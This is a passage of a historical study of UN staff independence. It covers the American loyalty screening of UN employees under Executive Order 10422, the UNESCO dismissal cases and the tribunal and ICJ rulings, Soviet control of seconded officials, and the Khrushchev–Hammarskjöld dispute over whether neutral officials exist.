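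The Court then dealt with the arguments on the American side, which its own summary of the opinion sets out (International Court of Justice):

| Argument for refusing to pay | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The Charter does not empower the Assembly to create a tribunal that binds the UN. | The power is implicit, because the Secretariat could not work efficiently without it. |
| The Assembly cannot create a body that binds the Assembly itself. | The Assembly alone could decide how to use its power, and it chose to create a judicial body. |
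| The Assembly controls the budget. | That control is not absolute. The Assembly has to honour the UN's obligations, and the awards are among them. |
| The Tribunal interferes with the Secretary-General's authority over staff. | The Assembly may limit that authority, and did so in the Statute. |
| The League's Assembly refused to pay awards in 1946. | The League was in very special circumstances, and the two situations were not alike. |

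The Court's answer on the budget mattered most for officials under pressure from home. If the Assembly could have voted down an award, a government with enough influence there could have blocked payment to any of its nationals who won a case. The Court held that the Assembly could not reject awards made within the Tribunal's powers. It noted that the Assembly could still amend the Statute and provide for some form of review, but considered the Assembly itself poorly suited to act as a judge, not least because the UN was a party to the disputes.

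Judges Alvarez, Hackworth (the American on the Court) and Levi Carneiro dissented. The Soviet judge, Kojevnikov, voted with the majority. The Court did not consider whether the eleven awards were correct. The Assembly's question also did not require it to decide whether the United States had broken Article 100 by its comments to Lie and its inquiries among his staff, and no court ever ruled on that.

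The Assembly took up the opinion that autumn. It agreed to set up a special indemnity fund for the Tribunal's awards, and the UN paid the eleven.

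## Executive Order 10422 and the staff who refused to comply, 1953–1975

By the time the UN paid the eleven dismissed Americans, the United States had replaced its secret comments of 1949 with a published procedure. President Truman signed the order establishing it on 9 January 1953. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* gives his original wording, which later presidents amended. The order covered every US citizen whom the UN Secretariat employed or was considering for a post. In the preamble, Truman cited the Commission of Jurists' view that the United States should give the Secretary-General information about subversive Americans but leave the choice of staff to him. Much of the later argument was about whether the United States could supply such information without taking over the choice.

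### The order as Truman signed it

The procedure had five steps:

1. The Secretary-General sent the person's name and identifying details to the Secretary of State, who forwarded them to the Civil Service Commission, the federal government's personnel agency.
2. The Commission searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police, and consulted schools, former employers and referees.
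3. If anything adverse came up, the FBI carried out a full field investigation, in which its agents made their own inquiries about the person. For staff whom the UN recruited internationally, the FBI did this in every case.
4. If the FBI's report contained adverse information, a regional loyalty board offered the person a hearing, with a right of appeal to a central Loyalty Review Board. These boards already judged federal employees under an order of 1947.
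5. The board sent its finding to the Secretary of State, with reasons in as much detail as security allowed, and the Secretary of State passed it to the Secretary-General.

The Secretary of State also had to tell the Secretary-General when investigators found nothing adverse, so the UN received a report, or loyalty clearance, on each American whose name it sent. If the information looked bad, the Secretary of State could forward it before the board finished its work, so that the Secretary-General could decide whether to act in the meantime.

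The boards had to decide whether, on all the evidence, there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty" of the employee to the US government. Such a doubt counted against the employee, unlike in a criminal trial, where it protects the accused. The test also had little to do with the job, since an official could keep the UN oath faithfully and still leave an American board doubtful of their loyalty to the United States.

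Truman listed six kinds of conduct that the boards could consider. The first five were sabotage or espionage, including knowingly associating with spies; treason or sedition; advocating revolution or force to change the American form of government; disclosing confidential US information without authority; and, for former federal employees, having served another government's interests while in that job. The sixth was much looser and covered membership of, or even "sympathetic association" with, any group that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. A board could therefore hold an official's friends and past sympathies against him without evidence that he had done anything for the group.

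### The Loyalty Board of June 1953

Truman's version of the procedure lasted less than five months. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) gives the amended text and dates each change. On 2 June 1953 President Eisenhower moved the cases to a new International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board of at least three members, all from the Civil Service Commission's own staff. (Today's text names the Office of Personnel Management, which replaced the Commission in 1978.)

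The new Board had to give people a written statement of the adverse information, let them answer it in writing, and offer a hearing at which they could have a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine. Under its own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operations of the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board* (1953), it could not make an adverse finding unless it had offered a hearing. These procedures were a great improvement on the secret comments to Lie.

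The hearing still had serious gaps. Security considerations limited the detail in the written statement, and the Board could rely on confidential information that the person could not read. The person could cross-examine witnesses who appeared before the Board, but not informants whose statements reached it only through FBI reports. Truman's order had let employees appeal adverse findings to the Loyalty Review Board, but Eisenhower's amendment allowed no appeal from the new Board.

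Part III of the order, which Eisenhower did not change, extended the scheme to any other public international organization that the United States belonged to. The organization's executive head and the Secretary of State only had to agree on arrangements, without a vote by the other member states. The new Board would cover agencies such as the World Health Organization and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO). The scheme also reached the International Monetary Fund, where Elizabeth Bentley, a former Communist, had accused an adviser, William Henry Taylor, of having belonged to a spy ring in the US Treasury. Taylor denied it in an affidavit. According to Time's *Red Hand in the Fund*, a loyalty board held hearings and accepted Bentley's account. A prosecutor could have taken a charge of espionage to court, but most of the people in this section faced no charge that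 definite.

### What officials expected of an advisory opinion

The United States maintained that none of this limited an executive head's freedom, because the Board's findings were only advisory. The text of the order supports this, and so does Franklin's record of the August 1953 briefing. There, the Board's members suggested an informal working group with the State Department to help them decide what to send to the Secretary-General. The Department's representatives refused because they wanted the Department to be only a channel.

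Yet American officials clearly expected the executive heads to take the advice. Matthews explained in his February circular that the United States would ask whether there was a reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty, while the Secretary-General would apply the jurists' test of actual or likely subversion. The Department's "expectation and hope" was that the American information would persuade him that the person failed his test as well. Matthews added that the difference between the tests would help convince other member states that the United States was not trying to destroy the Secretary-General's independence. If the Department expected both tests to give the same result, the difference served mainly a diplomatic purpose.

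At the August briefing, Ingram told the Board that employees and applicants presented different problems. An employee could appeal to a tribunal, so an executive head needed good grounds for a dismissal. The Board therefore decided to send adverse information about employees early only when the rest of the investigation was unlikely to change the assessment. The executive head had more freedom with applicants. Ingram explained that an executive head who received adverse information about an applicant might choose somebody else, and the investigation would then be cancelled. The Board agreed to be less restrictive about sending information early in applicants' cases.

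This arrangement largely defeated the right to a hearing. An applicant could lose a post because an FBI inquiry was unfinished, and once the case had been cancelled, the Board made no finding and so offered no hearing. The Board also agreed to pass on "suitability information", the American civil service's term for facts about a person's character and conduct, although the order set a standard only for loyalty. But it decided to send a plain clearance, without the allegations, if the favourable evidence outweighed the adverse evidence.

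Neither Truman's order nor today's amended version requires an organization to wait for clearance before hiring an American. But when the State Department sent the order to Lie, it asked him to postpone all new appointments of Americans until the procedure was fully working. In his reply, Lie welcomed the American help but did not mention the request, because the General Assembly had not yet discussed the matter. Waiting for clearance still became the practice. In 1963 Otto Otepka, a State Department security official, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that the order required a full field investigation before appointment, though he was probably describing how officials applied it.

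The American argument is fairly good for people already on the staff but weak for applicants. The executive head could read the Board's reasons, disagree and keep a staff member, and a tribunal could review the decision if he let the person go. But a long investigation could end an applicant's candidacy without anyone deciding to reject it, and an organization did not have to explain why it preferred another candidate. By waiting for clearance, an organization therefore gave the American government real influence over which Americans it hired.

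### The refusals at UNESCO

The most important challenge to the order came from Americans at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. The International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956) describes in detail the case of one of them, Peter Duberg. He joined UNESCO on a fixed-term contract in June 1949, and renewals extended it to 31 December 1954.

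In February 1953 the US representative to UNESCO sent Duberg a loyalty questionnaire, which he did not answer. UNESCO's member states had not yet considered the order. They debated it that July at a special session of the General Conference, according to papers UNESCO later filed with the International Court of Justice. At the same session they appointed Luther Evans, the US Librarian of Congress, as Director-General by 39 votes to 17, according to *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1953), a journal's summary of the meeting. Evans then had to decide what to do about Americans whom his own government wanted removed.

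Duberg received another questionnaire in February 1954, this time from the Loyalty Board, and again did not reply. In June the Board invited him to appear before it at the US Embassy in Paris. On 13 July he told Evans that he would not go, for reasons of conscience. A week earlier Evans had announced that UNESCO would offer a further year to all professional staff whose contracts were about to expire, provided that they met the required standards of efficiency, competence and integrity and that UNESCO needed their services.

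On 13 August Evans told Duberg that he would not be offered a renewal. He wrote that a hearing would have given Duberg "an opportunity of dispelling suspicions and disproving allegations which may exist regarding you", and that he could not regard Duberg's refusal to attend as consistent with the high standards of integrity UNESCO required. Nobody disputed Duberg's competence or efficiency.

Evans's reasoning was weak even on American terms. He referred only to allegations that "may exist", so he did not claim to know of any. The order required the US government to offer a hearing, but it did not require the employee to attend, and it set no penalty for leaving a questionnaire unanswered. Evans treated attending the hearing, a safeguard Washington had created for the employee's benefit, as a duty Duberg owed to UNESCO.

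Boel (2019) reports in *An American Paradox* that Evans removed seven Americans at the US government's request because they refused to submit to a loyalty investigation. In an eighth case Boel describes, Julian Behrstock agreed to testify about himself but not about others, and Evans rejected the American request to dismiss him. That request probably explains why a British member of Parliament asked about an American demand for the dismissal of eight people (Hansard, 1954). Behrstock's case shows that an executive head could refuse such a request, as the United States had always maintained. It also suggests that Evans cared more about whether staff cooperated with the Board than about what the Board might find.

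Ingram knew of only four people in all the international organizations who had refused to fill in the form by August 1953, and the State Department was arranging to have them investigated anyway. About 2,000 Americans had worked for the UN alone the year before, so nearly everyone seems to have complied. The count of refusals leaves out people who resigned, or who never applied because they did not want the FBI to question their neighbours.

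### The tribunal's judgments of 1955

Duberg appealed to UNESCO's internal Appeals Board, and on 2 November 1954 a majority of the board advised Evans to reverse his decision. Evans declined on 25 November. In February 1955 Duberg took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also hears staff disputes from other agencies. UNESCO had accepted the Tribunal's authority in 1953 and extended its acceptance on 20 December 1954, eleven days before Duberg's contract ran out.

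Three colleagues, David Leff, Mrs Wilcox and Mrs Bernstein, brought similar complaints. The Tribunal had already heard a case from Leff in September 1954. According to the summary of *Leff v. United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1957), it concerned his refusal to appear before a national judicial authority and whether the Director-General had the power to order him to do so.

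UNESCO's main defence was that, under its staff rules, a fixed-term appointment expired on the agreed date without notice or compensation. The Tribunal replied that this rule dealt only with the length of a contract and did not prevent the Tribunal from examining a decision on renewal. Evans had promised to renew the contracts of everyone who met his conditions, but had then made an exception of Duberg solely on the ground of integrity. Whether he could do so depended on the staff regulations, which the Tribunal had the power to interpret.

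On 26 April 1955 the Tribunal ruled for Duberg, Leff and Wilcox, and on 29 October for Bernstein. It awarded them money and rejected Evans's view that refusing to appear before the Loyalty Board showed a lack of integrity. UNESCO's Executive Board, which represents its member states, objected to the Tribunal considering whether Evans had used his power over renewals for the good of the service. It also objected to the Tribunal considering what attitude a Director-General should take towards a member state, particularly when that state was carrying out its own policy.

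These objections suggest that the Tribunal saw the refusals as part of a dispute between the officials and their government, which Evans should not have helped the government to win. That seems right. An official's integrity under the staff regulations depends on how he treats the organization and its work, and refusing to discuss his politics with an American board does not damage UNESCO. If such a refusal became misconduct whenever a government took offence, any member state could create new duties for UNESCO's staff by setting up a board.

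The judgments caused some embarrassment in London. In early November 1955 a member of Parliament asked the government to seek Evans's resignation. The minister, Sir David Eccles, answered "No", and Hansard (1955) records no further explanation. Later that month Lord John Hope, for the Foreign Office, told another member that the question of action in the United Nations did not arise because the ILO Tribunal was the competent body. He noted that the Tribunal had ruled for officials of both UNESCO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (Hansard (1955)).

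### The International Court's opinion of 1956

In November 1955 UNESCO's Executive Board challenged the four judgments before the International Court of Justice. The Tribunal's statute allowed a challenge only for lack of jurisdiction or a fundamental error of procedure, and the Board argued that the Tribunal had lacked jurisdiction. The officials would have had no right to challenge the judgments if they had lost. They also could not address the Court directly, so their lawyer's arguments reached the judges through UNESCO, their opponent. The Court dispensed with oral hearings, at which only UNESCO could have spoken, and decided by nine votes to four that the procedure was fair enough to go ahead.

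The main issue was whether Duberg was in the same position as a stranger applying for a job. An unsuccessful applicant could not go to the Tribunal, as the Court accepted. If a renewal was just a new appointment, neither could Duberg. The judges found several reasons to treat it differently:

- UNESCO's regulations described fixed-term contracts as "renewable", which implied that a renewal continued the old contract.
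- The question of renewal arose while the person was still on the staff.
- In practice, UNESCO renewed the contracts of most people whose work and conduct were satisfactory.
- Evans's announcement of July 1954 had linked the expiring contracts to their renewal, and an official could reasonably argue that it bound UNESCO.

Evans had also weakened his own case. On 29 November 1954, four days after he rejected the Appeals Board's advice on Duberg, he told a committee of UNESCO's General Conference in Montevideo that the regulations obliged him to renew the contracts of staff who met all the requirements, unless he could cite the needs of UNESCO's programme.

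The Court found that Duberg's complaint needed only a substantial connection with his contract and the staff regulations for the Tribunal to have jurisdiction, and it did not decide whether he had a right to renewal. The judges also rejected the argument that they should interpret the Tribunal's powers narrowly out of respect for state sovereignty, since the dispute was between an organization and its employee. On 23 October 1956 they held by ten votes to three that the Tribunal had been competent to hear the complaints and that its judgments could no longer be challenged.

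The Court declined, by nine votes to four, to answer the Executive Board's questions about the Director-General's use of his powers and his relations with a member state, because they concerned the merits, which the Board had no right to bring before it. Judge Kojevnikov, from the Soviet Union, thought the Court should have answered them and upheld the Tribunal on both points. As in 1954, the Court did not rule on what the United States had done.

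The result was still an important advance for staff without permanent posts, because people on fixed terms at UNESCO could now win their cases, unlike the Americans on temporary contracts at the UN in 1953. Permanent staff could also be dismissed, as happened in *Froma v. United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1958). Froma was presumably among Boel's seven, whose removal the Tribunal judged illegal. But Boel adds that the dismissals stood, so the seven did not get their jobs back.

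A more careful executive head could also easily avoid the new protection. Evans had promised renewals to everyone who qualified and had then told Duberg in writing why he was an exception, which gave the Tribunal a promise and a stated reason to examine. If Evans had made no general promise and had let the contract expire without explanation, Duberg would have had a much harder case.

### The amendments of 1958 and 1975

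The judgments did not affect the order, because neither the Tribunal nor the Court had power over American law. Eisenhower amended the order again in April 1958. The Office of the Federal Register's notes list this change only under Part I, so it altered the procedure but not the standard or the grounds.

*Executive Order 11890* (Ford, 1975) made the larger changes on 10 December 1975. It cut back the investigations, rewrote the ground about membership of political groups, and made the inquiries subject to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies handle personal records.

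| | January 1953 | From December 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial check | Federal and congressional files, local police, schools, employers and referees | Files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission, military intelligence and similar agencies |
| Non-professional jobs of up to six months | Same check as for other staff | State Department files only, unless they contain something adverse |
| People with an earlier clearance | No exemption | No new check for most people who have been out of international or federal service for a year or less |
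| Full FBI investigation | All internationally recruited staff, and others if the check finds something adverse | Only if the check finds something adverse |
| Political groups | Membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, a group on the Attorney General's list | Knowing membership with intent to further the aims of a group that unlawfully advocates or uses violence, or active participation in one |

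Ford's wording required evidence that an official had taken an active part in a violent or revolutionary group, or had joined one knowing its aims and intending to advance them. Friendships and old sympathies were no longer enough. Because of the file check, FBI agents no longer questioned people about most American candidates.

Ford kept the loyalty test. If investigators found adverse information, an American who wanted to work for the UN, the World Health Organization or UNESCO still had to convince the Board that there was no reasonable doubt about his or her loyalty to the United States. American courts did not rule against the order until the 1980s.

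## Soviet secondment and the dispute over neutral officials, 1946–1985

The Soviet Union chose and vetted its own candidates before the UN saw their names, so Soviet citizens at the UN never faced anything like the American loyalty board. Moscow lent them to the UN for a few years and then took them back. By 1984 the Soviet Union had 773 nationals in the UN and its agencies, 469 of them in the UN proper, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985).

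US intelligence agencies prepared this report for the committee. They described the system in great detail but rarely gave their evidence, and they were writing about an adversary. However, UN personnel files from the 1950s and the accounts of Soviet defectors support the report's main points.

### How Moscow controlled its officials

Soviet authorities chose which citizens could apply for UN jobs. The Foreign Ministry collected nominations from its own staff and from other ministries. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, investigated the candidates, and the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved each one. Nominations for Under Secretary-General, the senior Soviet post, went up to the Politburo, the party's highest body. Ministries came to regard particular UN jobs as their property. The KGB even controlled the staff of the UN's information office in Moscow, which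 handled the applications and formally belonged to the Secretariat.

The Secretary-General could reject these candidates, and UN departments often did, but he could not hire a Soviet citizen whom Moscow distrusted. Because Moscow supplied every candidate, it did not need the formal right of consent that the Preparatory Commission had refused.

Short contracts gave Moscow a further hold over Soviet officials. In *Position of U.S.S.R. Nationals in the Secretariat* (1958), McDiarmid, the UN's acting director of personnel, reminded Hammarskjöld that the contract of Sergei Bratchikov, who ran the Moscow information office, would expire in six days. Bratchikov had served for nearly four years and was on a one-year contract. McDiarmid understood that Hammarskjöld would discuss the matter with Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative at the UN, before deciding. An official in Bratchikov's position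 could see that his job depended on Sobolev's opinion of him, even if Sobolev never gave him an instruction. The tribunals later considered this power over extensions in the cases of Rosescu, a Romanian official, and Yakimetz, a Soviet one.

Moscow also decided what happened to officials when they went home. The Soviet mission to the UN assessed each of them, and the local party secretary and a KGB security officer added comments. Officials also had to estimate in an annual report how valuable their UN post was to the Soviet Union. *Moscow's U.N. Outpost* (Pilon and Levchenko 1983), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quotes a former Soviet employee of the UN. He said that neglecting UN work brought at most a reprimand from the Secretary-General, but if you disobeyed the head of your section at the mission, "you are a dead man". He was probably exaggerating,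 but the mission could clearly threaten people with far worse than the UN could.

The Preparatory Commission had already doubted that officials could put the international interest first if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future". Hammarskjöld later quoted this passage at Oxford.

### The salary kickbacks

Soviet officials at the UN remained dependent on their government despite their good UN pay. Each official handed his entire UN salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission. The clerk gave him back the salary of a mission diplomat of the same rank, plus 10 per cent, and an allowance that usually did not cover the rent if he lived outside the Soviet compound. When he left the UN, he also had to hand over the hard currency he had paid into its pension fund.

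The American agencies traced the kickbacks to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that recent graduates in international organizations were earning three times his salary and buying Western cars. He sat on the Central Committee and got his way. The kickbacks seem to have begun out of jealousy rather than as a plan to control the officials, but they left the officials dependent on the mission for their income, with no UN pension to live on if they fell out with Moscow.

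The amount of money involved is uncertain. The agencies estimated that the Soviet Union received about $20 million a year from its staff across the whole UN system. Pilon, writing again for Heritage as Geran (1984), in *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR*, gave a figure of $15.2 million out of the $22.7 million that Soviet Secretariat staff earned. Neither the agencies nor Geran showed the calculation. Sergey Smirnov, a senior adviser at the Soviet mission, told Heritage that Soviet officials paid none of their salaries to the state. But Arkady Shevchenko, the UN's Under Secretary-General from 1973 until he defected to the United States in 1978, had received only $1,000 a month, a small part of his salary, according to Pilon and Levchenko. Smirnov's denial is not credible given the testimony of Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official to have worked under the system.

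### The mission as employer

New Soviet arrivals reported to the mission before they reported to the UN. They belonged to a party group, answered to a supervisor at the mission and were watched by its security officer. They had to report every contact with foreigners, including meetings for work. Some avoided eating with Western friends in the UN's restaurants because they did not want to fill in the required form. Geran adds that nearly all except the most senior lived in a Soviet compound in the Bronx.

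Shevchenko described the top of this system in his memoir, as reported in the New York Times article *Spying at the U.N* (Sciolino, 1985). He often went to the morning briefing at the Soviet mission, where he received explicit instructions on how to do his UN job. He wrote that candidates promised to use their posts in Soviet interests before the Soviet Union nominated them, and concluded that "every Soviet national who takes the organization's oath must commit perjury."

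The mission thus did give explicit instructions, but on its own premises, where the UN could not find out about them. It usually had little need to, because an official whom the party had selected, whose contract was about to run out and whose income came from the mission could work out for himself what it wanted. A UN investigator would therefore have found little evidence of a breach of Article 100.

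An incident in Geneva illustrates this. Every year about 500 schoolchildren held a mock General Assembly in the UN's Palace of Nations. In 1978 a boy representing the United Arab Emirates proposed abolishing the separate seats of Ukraine and Byelorussia, and the children voted for it. By the American agencies' account, the Soviet ambassador woke the Palace's director, Luigi Cottafavi, the next morning and demanded that he end the event. Cottafavi explained that it committed the UN to nothing. But when the children arrived, the doors were locked on the orders of Vladimir Lobachev, the Soviet official in charge of conference services, who had not consulted Cottafavi.

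The agencies had more serious examples. During a 1962 debate on the Congo, the Soviet Under Secretary-General passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, in full view of the other delegations. According to Pilon and Levchenko, two American economists accused a Soviet official, Stanislav Menshikov, of altering the statistics in their 1976 study for the UN to make the prospects of a new international economic order look better.

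Yet Soviet officials also did ordinary UN work, and the Secretariat wanted more of it. In 1958 its statisticians were eager to hire T. V. Ryabushkin, a Moscow professor they knew and respected. Hammarskjöld said in 1961 that seconded officials who were true to their Charter obligations performed "valuable service", but he objected to having too many of them.

### The offer of permanent contracts in 1957

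In its first decade the UN had very few Soviet officials. The Soviet government regarded the organization as pro-American and feared that people it sent to New York would defect. In August 1955, 19 Soviet nationals held professional and senior posts, not counting language staff. McDiarmid's files show this number rose to 25 a year later, 28 in May 1957 and 34 in March 1958. Another 29 worked as translators, interpreters and other language staff. The UN's "desirable range", the number of posts it considered a country's fair share, was 136 to 181 for the Soviet Union. No other country was so far below its range.

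Part of the reason was the quality of the candidates. J. A. C. Robertson, then the UN's director of personnel, went to Moscow in 1957 and interviewed 40 people for professional posts, several of whom he considered "hopeless". Sobolev and Vasily Kuznetsov, of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, admitted that they had not sent the UN their best people. The two sides also haggled over rank. The UN offered one candidate, Jamaza Bocharova, a middle-ranking post in its Bureau of Social Affairs. The Soviet delegation wanted her to be a director and refused when the UN raised its offer by one grade.

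But the UN was also holding back. Robertson told Hammarskjöld that he had set a target of 40 Soviet officials, to be reached "by easy stages", and would keep the number there "unless or until the quality improves". He had not told the Russians about the target, which was less than a third of the minimum the UN considered fair. Robertson had professional reasons for this ceiling, but Soviet suspicions that the Secretariat was keeping their nationals out would have been partly right.

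On 26 November 1957 Hammarskjöld sent the Soviet representative a note offering to consider permanent contracts for some of these officials, starting with the language staff, whose experience the UN particularly wanted to keep. He would do so only if the Soviet government first assured him that it would not recall permanent staff unilaterally and would release them from any duty to return to its service. Without this assurance, Moscow could have ended a permanent contract at any time.

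In exchange, Hammarskjöld promised to make sure that each permanent appointment was "agreeable to the USSR Government" before he considered it. This concession gave the Soviet Union a veto over which of its nationals could have a career at the UN. Hammarskjöld presumably judged that an official whom Moscow had approved once and then released would be more independent than one it could recall every year. He was probably right, but Moscow was unlikely to release its most independent-minded nationals.

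By March 1958 the Soviet government had sent no formal reply, although members of its delegation hinted that the reply would be positive. Whatever it was, it did not lead to a Soviet career service at the UN. In 1968 the Soviet delegate Platon Morozov demanded that the UN stop issuing permanent contracts to anyone. In 1984 Geran found that all of the roughly 200 Soviet professionals in the Secretariat were on fixed-term contracts.

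Lichenstein (1986), in *By Breaking the Rules, Moscow Keeps a Tight Grip on the U.N.*, another Heritage paper, compared this with other countries' staff. Among professionals, 19.5 per cent of Americans, 31.1 per cent of West Europeans and 39.7 per cent of Africans had fixed-term contracts. He counted 442 of the 446 Soviet staff in the UN, professional or not, as having such contracts, or 96.8 per cent. The percentage fits 432 better than 442, so one of the two figures is wrong, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

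### How many were intelligence officers

Some Soviet officials worked for the KGB or the GRU, the military intelligence service. Nobody outside the Soviet government seriously disputed this in the 1980s. A UN post was useful cover because UN staff, unlike Soviet diplomats, could travel freely around the United States. In 1973 Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer who worked as a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference on Long Island. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year. Andreyev then offered financial help in return for classified documents, and left the country after a quiet American protest.

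American estimates of how many officials did such work ranged from a quarter to a half:

| Estimate | Whom it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 per cent | Soviet staff in the Secretariat who were intelligence officers | US intelligence agencies, for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |
| About 30 per cent | Soviet UN employees who were KGB officers | The FBI, in Pilon and Levchenko |
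| Over a third | Soviet employees "involved in espionage activities" | The FBI, in Geran |
| Over a third | Secretariat staff from all communist countries who were secret police officers | Shevchenko, in Pilon and Levchenko |
| 35 to 50 per cent | Soviet-bloc staff who were intelligence agents | Lichenstein, who gave no source |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. An intelligence officer is a full-time employee of the KGB or GRU, whereas somebody "involved in espionage" may be a translator who passed on gossip at the KGB's request. The agencies said that many other Soviet officials cooperated with the KGB in this way, and counting some of them would easily raise the share from a quarter to a third. Shevchenko's estimate also covered East Europeans and others. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ordering Drastic Cuts in Soviet U.N. Staff* reports him as saying that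 a third of all Soviet-bloc citizens at the UN gathered intelligence, which is a broader category than intelligence officers.

None of the sources was disinterested. The FBI had to watch these people, and Pilon and Levchenko wanted the government to give it more resources to do so. Heritage was campaigning against Soviet influence at the UN. Shevchenko was the best placed of the witnesses because he had seen the system from the inside, but he had broken with Moscow, and his knowledge of the Secretariat ended in 1978. The agencies behind the Senate committee's report had the same adversary as the FBI but still arrived at the lowest figure, which is some reason to prefer it. A quarter of the 469 Soviet staff in the UN proper would be about 117 people. There is no support for Lichenstein's upper figure.

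In March 1986 the United States ordered the Soviet mission to cut its staff from 275 to 170 by 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Irate Over U.N. Staff Cuts, Charge U.S. With Own Spy Motive* reported that the Soviet news agency Tass replied by accusing the Americans themselves of exploiting the UN's presence in New York for espionage. Geran had written that well-informed insiders doubted whether any American at the UN worked for US intelligence.

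Tass was partly right about American officials serving their government. Pedro Sanjuan, an American, was a political affairs director at the UN from 1983 to 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Official Charged in Money Laundering* (2005), he was there at the US government's behest to "spy on the spies". An official who accepts such a task breaks the same oath as a Soviet librarian who buys secrets. His case does not show that the United States had a system like the Soviet one, but it makes it harder to believe that the country never used its nationals this way.

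The exact share of spies mattered less to the independence of the staff than the position of the other Soviet officials, who made up about three quarters of the total by the agencies' own figures. They too had to respond to KGB requests for help and depended on the mission for their pay and their next job.

### Khrushchev's case against neutral officials

The Soviet government defended treating its nationals at the UN as its own people on the principle that no official could be above national and class interests. It held that those who claimed to be neutral were deceiving others or themselves.

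The Congo crisis turned this into an open dispute. In July 1960 the Security Council sent UN troops to the newly independent country at its government's request. The government then split into rival factions with different foreign backers, and Hammarskjöld had to carry out a resolution that no longer made clear whom he should help. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accused him of siding with the colonial powers and told him to resign.

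Khrushchev set out his wider argument on 3 October, at the UN General Assembly's *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He argued that no single Secretary-General could fairly interpret and carry out decisions on behalf of capitalist, socialist and neutral states, whose interests differed, because "there are not, and never were, any saints on earth". He proposed replacing the post with an executive of three people, one from each group of states. This became known as the troika, after the Russian sledge drawn by three horses.

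He was more even-handed than his attack on Hammarskjöld suggests. He said a Secretary-General from a socialist country would not work either, because the West would have no faith in such a person, "and that would be understandable". He asked why, in that case, the socialist countries should trust the West's candidate. He also pointed out that disarmament plans envisaged an international armed force, whose commander would decide matters of life and death by his own conscience. Communists and capitalists, he said, had different ideas of what conscience required.

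Khrushchev also argued that the UN's executive had to change because world power had shifted. In a speech in Moscow that October, which Zorin (1960) sent to the Assembly in *Letter Dated 21 October 1960 from the Permanent Representative*, he said the founders had designed the UN for the world of 1945. Since then, he said, the socialist countries had come to hold over a third of the world's people and produce over a third of its output, and many former colonies had become independent.

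His complaint that the Secretariat was Western had a good deal of truth. The American intelligence agencies acknowledged that the United States and Western Europe had been overrepresented from the beginning. Permanent contracts made this hard to correct, since people hired in the UN's early years could keep their posts until they retired. The complaint would have been stronger if the Soviet government had filled more of its own share of posts and accepted Hammarskjöld's 1957 offer.

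The troika was a poor remedy, however. Time's *The Three Horses* observed that the three executives would have had to be unanimous, giving Moscow a veto over every step the UN took. Khrushchev's only reply to the charge of paralysis was that their task would be to find decisions everybody could accept. The Security Council already had that task and had failed at it in the Congo. The proposal would also have ended the idea of an international staff, since each executive would have answered to the states that had put him in office.

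### Hammarskjöld's reply

Hammarskjöld (1960) refused to resign, answering on the afternoon of Khrushchev's speech that the office mattered more than the man who held it. He gave a fuller reply at Oxford on 30 May 1961, beginning with an article by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who had interviewed Khrushchev in Moscow. According to Lippmann, Khrushchev had said that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld left open whether this summed up Soviet policy, but he took the idea seriously because he had also heard it from non-communists. He said that if the idea was correct, the whole experiment of an international civil service since 1919 rested on a mistake.

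His reply depends on separating two meanings of neutrality. In one sense, a neutral official never takes a stand on a political question. The League's Secretariat had tried to work that way, but the UN Charter made it impossible. Article 98 lets the Assembly and the Security Council give the Secretary-General political tasks, and Article 99 lets him bring threats to peace before the Council. If he refused to act whenever a member objected, he would be failing to carry out decisions the UN had properly taken.

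In the other sense, a neutral official is one who does not let national interests or ideology influence what he does. Hammarskjöld thought this was both possible and required. Officials could have sympathies and ideals of their own, but they had to know what these were and check themselves, as a judge does. Besides their conscience, they had the Charter, international law, the UN's earlier decisions and regular consultation with governments to guide them. These would never settle everything, and how officials used their remaining discretion was a question of integrity. Two weeks later he told a press conference that there was no neutral man, but there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

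This is a good answer to the claim that neutrality is psychologically impossible. We accept that judges have opinions, and we can often tell from their reasons whether they have followed the law. It is less effective against Khrushchev's point about trust. A government that loses an argument over the Congo cannot see the Secretary-General's motives, and his assurance that he has checked himself will not satisfy it.

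The comparison with judges also fails for many of the officials Hammarskjöld was defending. In many countries a judge has a secure post, and the government cannot cut his salary or move him to another job because it dislikes a judgment. Soviet officials had no such protection. They may have been as capable of integrity as anyone else, but their government had arranged their careers so that they would suffer badly for acting on it. Khrushchev's doctrine was therefore partly self-fulfilling, at least for the officials he sent.

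Hammarskjöld accepted that the UN needed some seconded staff for special tasks, but thought it would be in trouble if short-term officials made up more than about a third of the Secretariat. He gave no calculation for this limit, and it is best read as a warning. Some governments were then pressing to make fixed terms the rule, with an "intergovernmental" secretariat of officials assigned by their own states.

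Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in Africa that September. The UN kept a single Secretary-General, and U Thant of Burma took over the post. But the Soviet Union gained a place close to him when Thant invited Viktor Lesiovskiy, a KGB officer, to become one of his assistants. The American agencies believed that the KGB kept this post into the 1980s.

### Sharing out the posts

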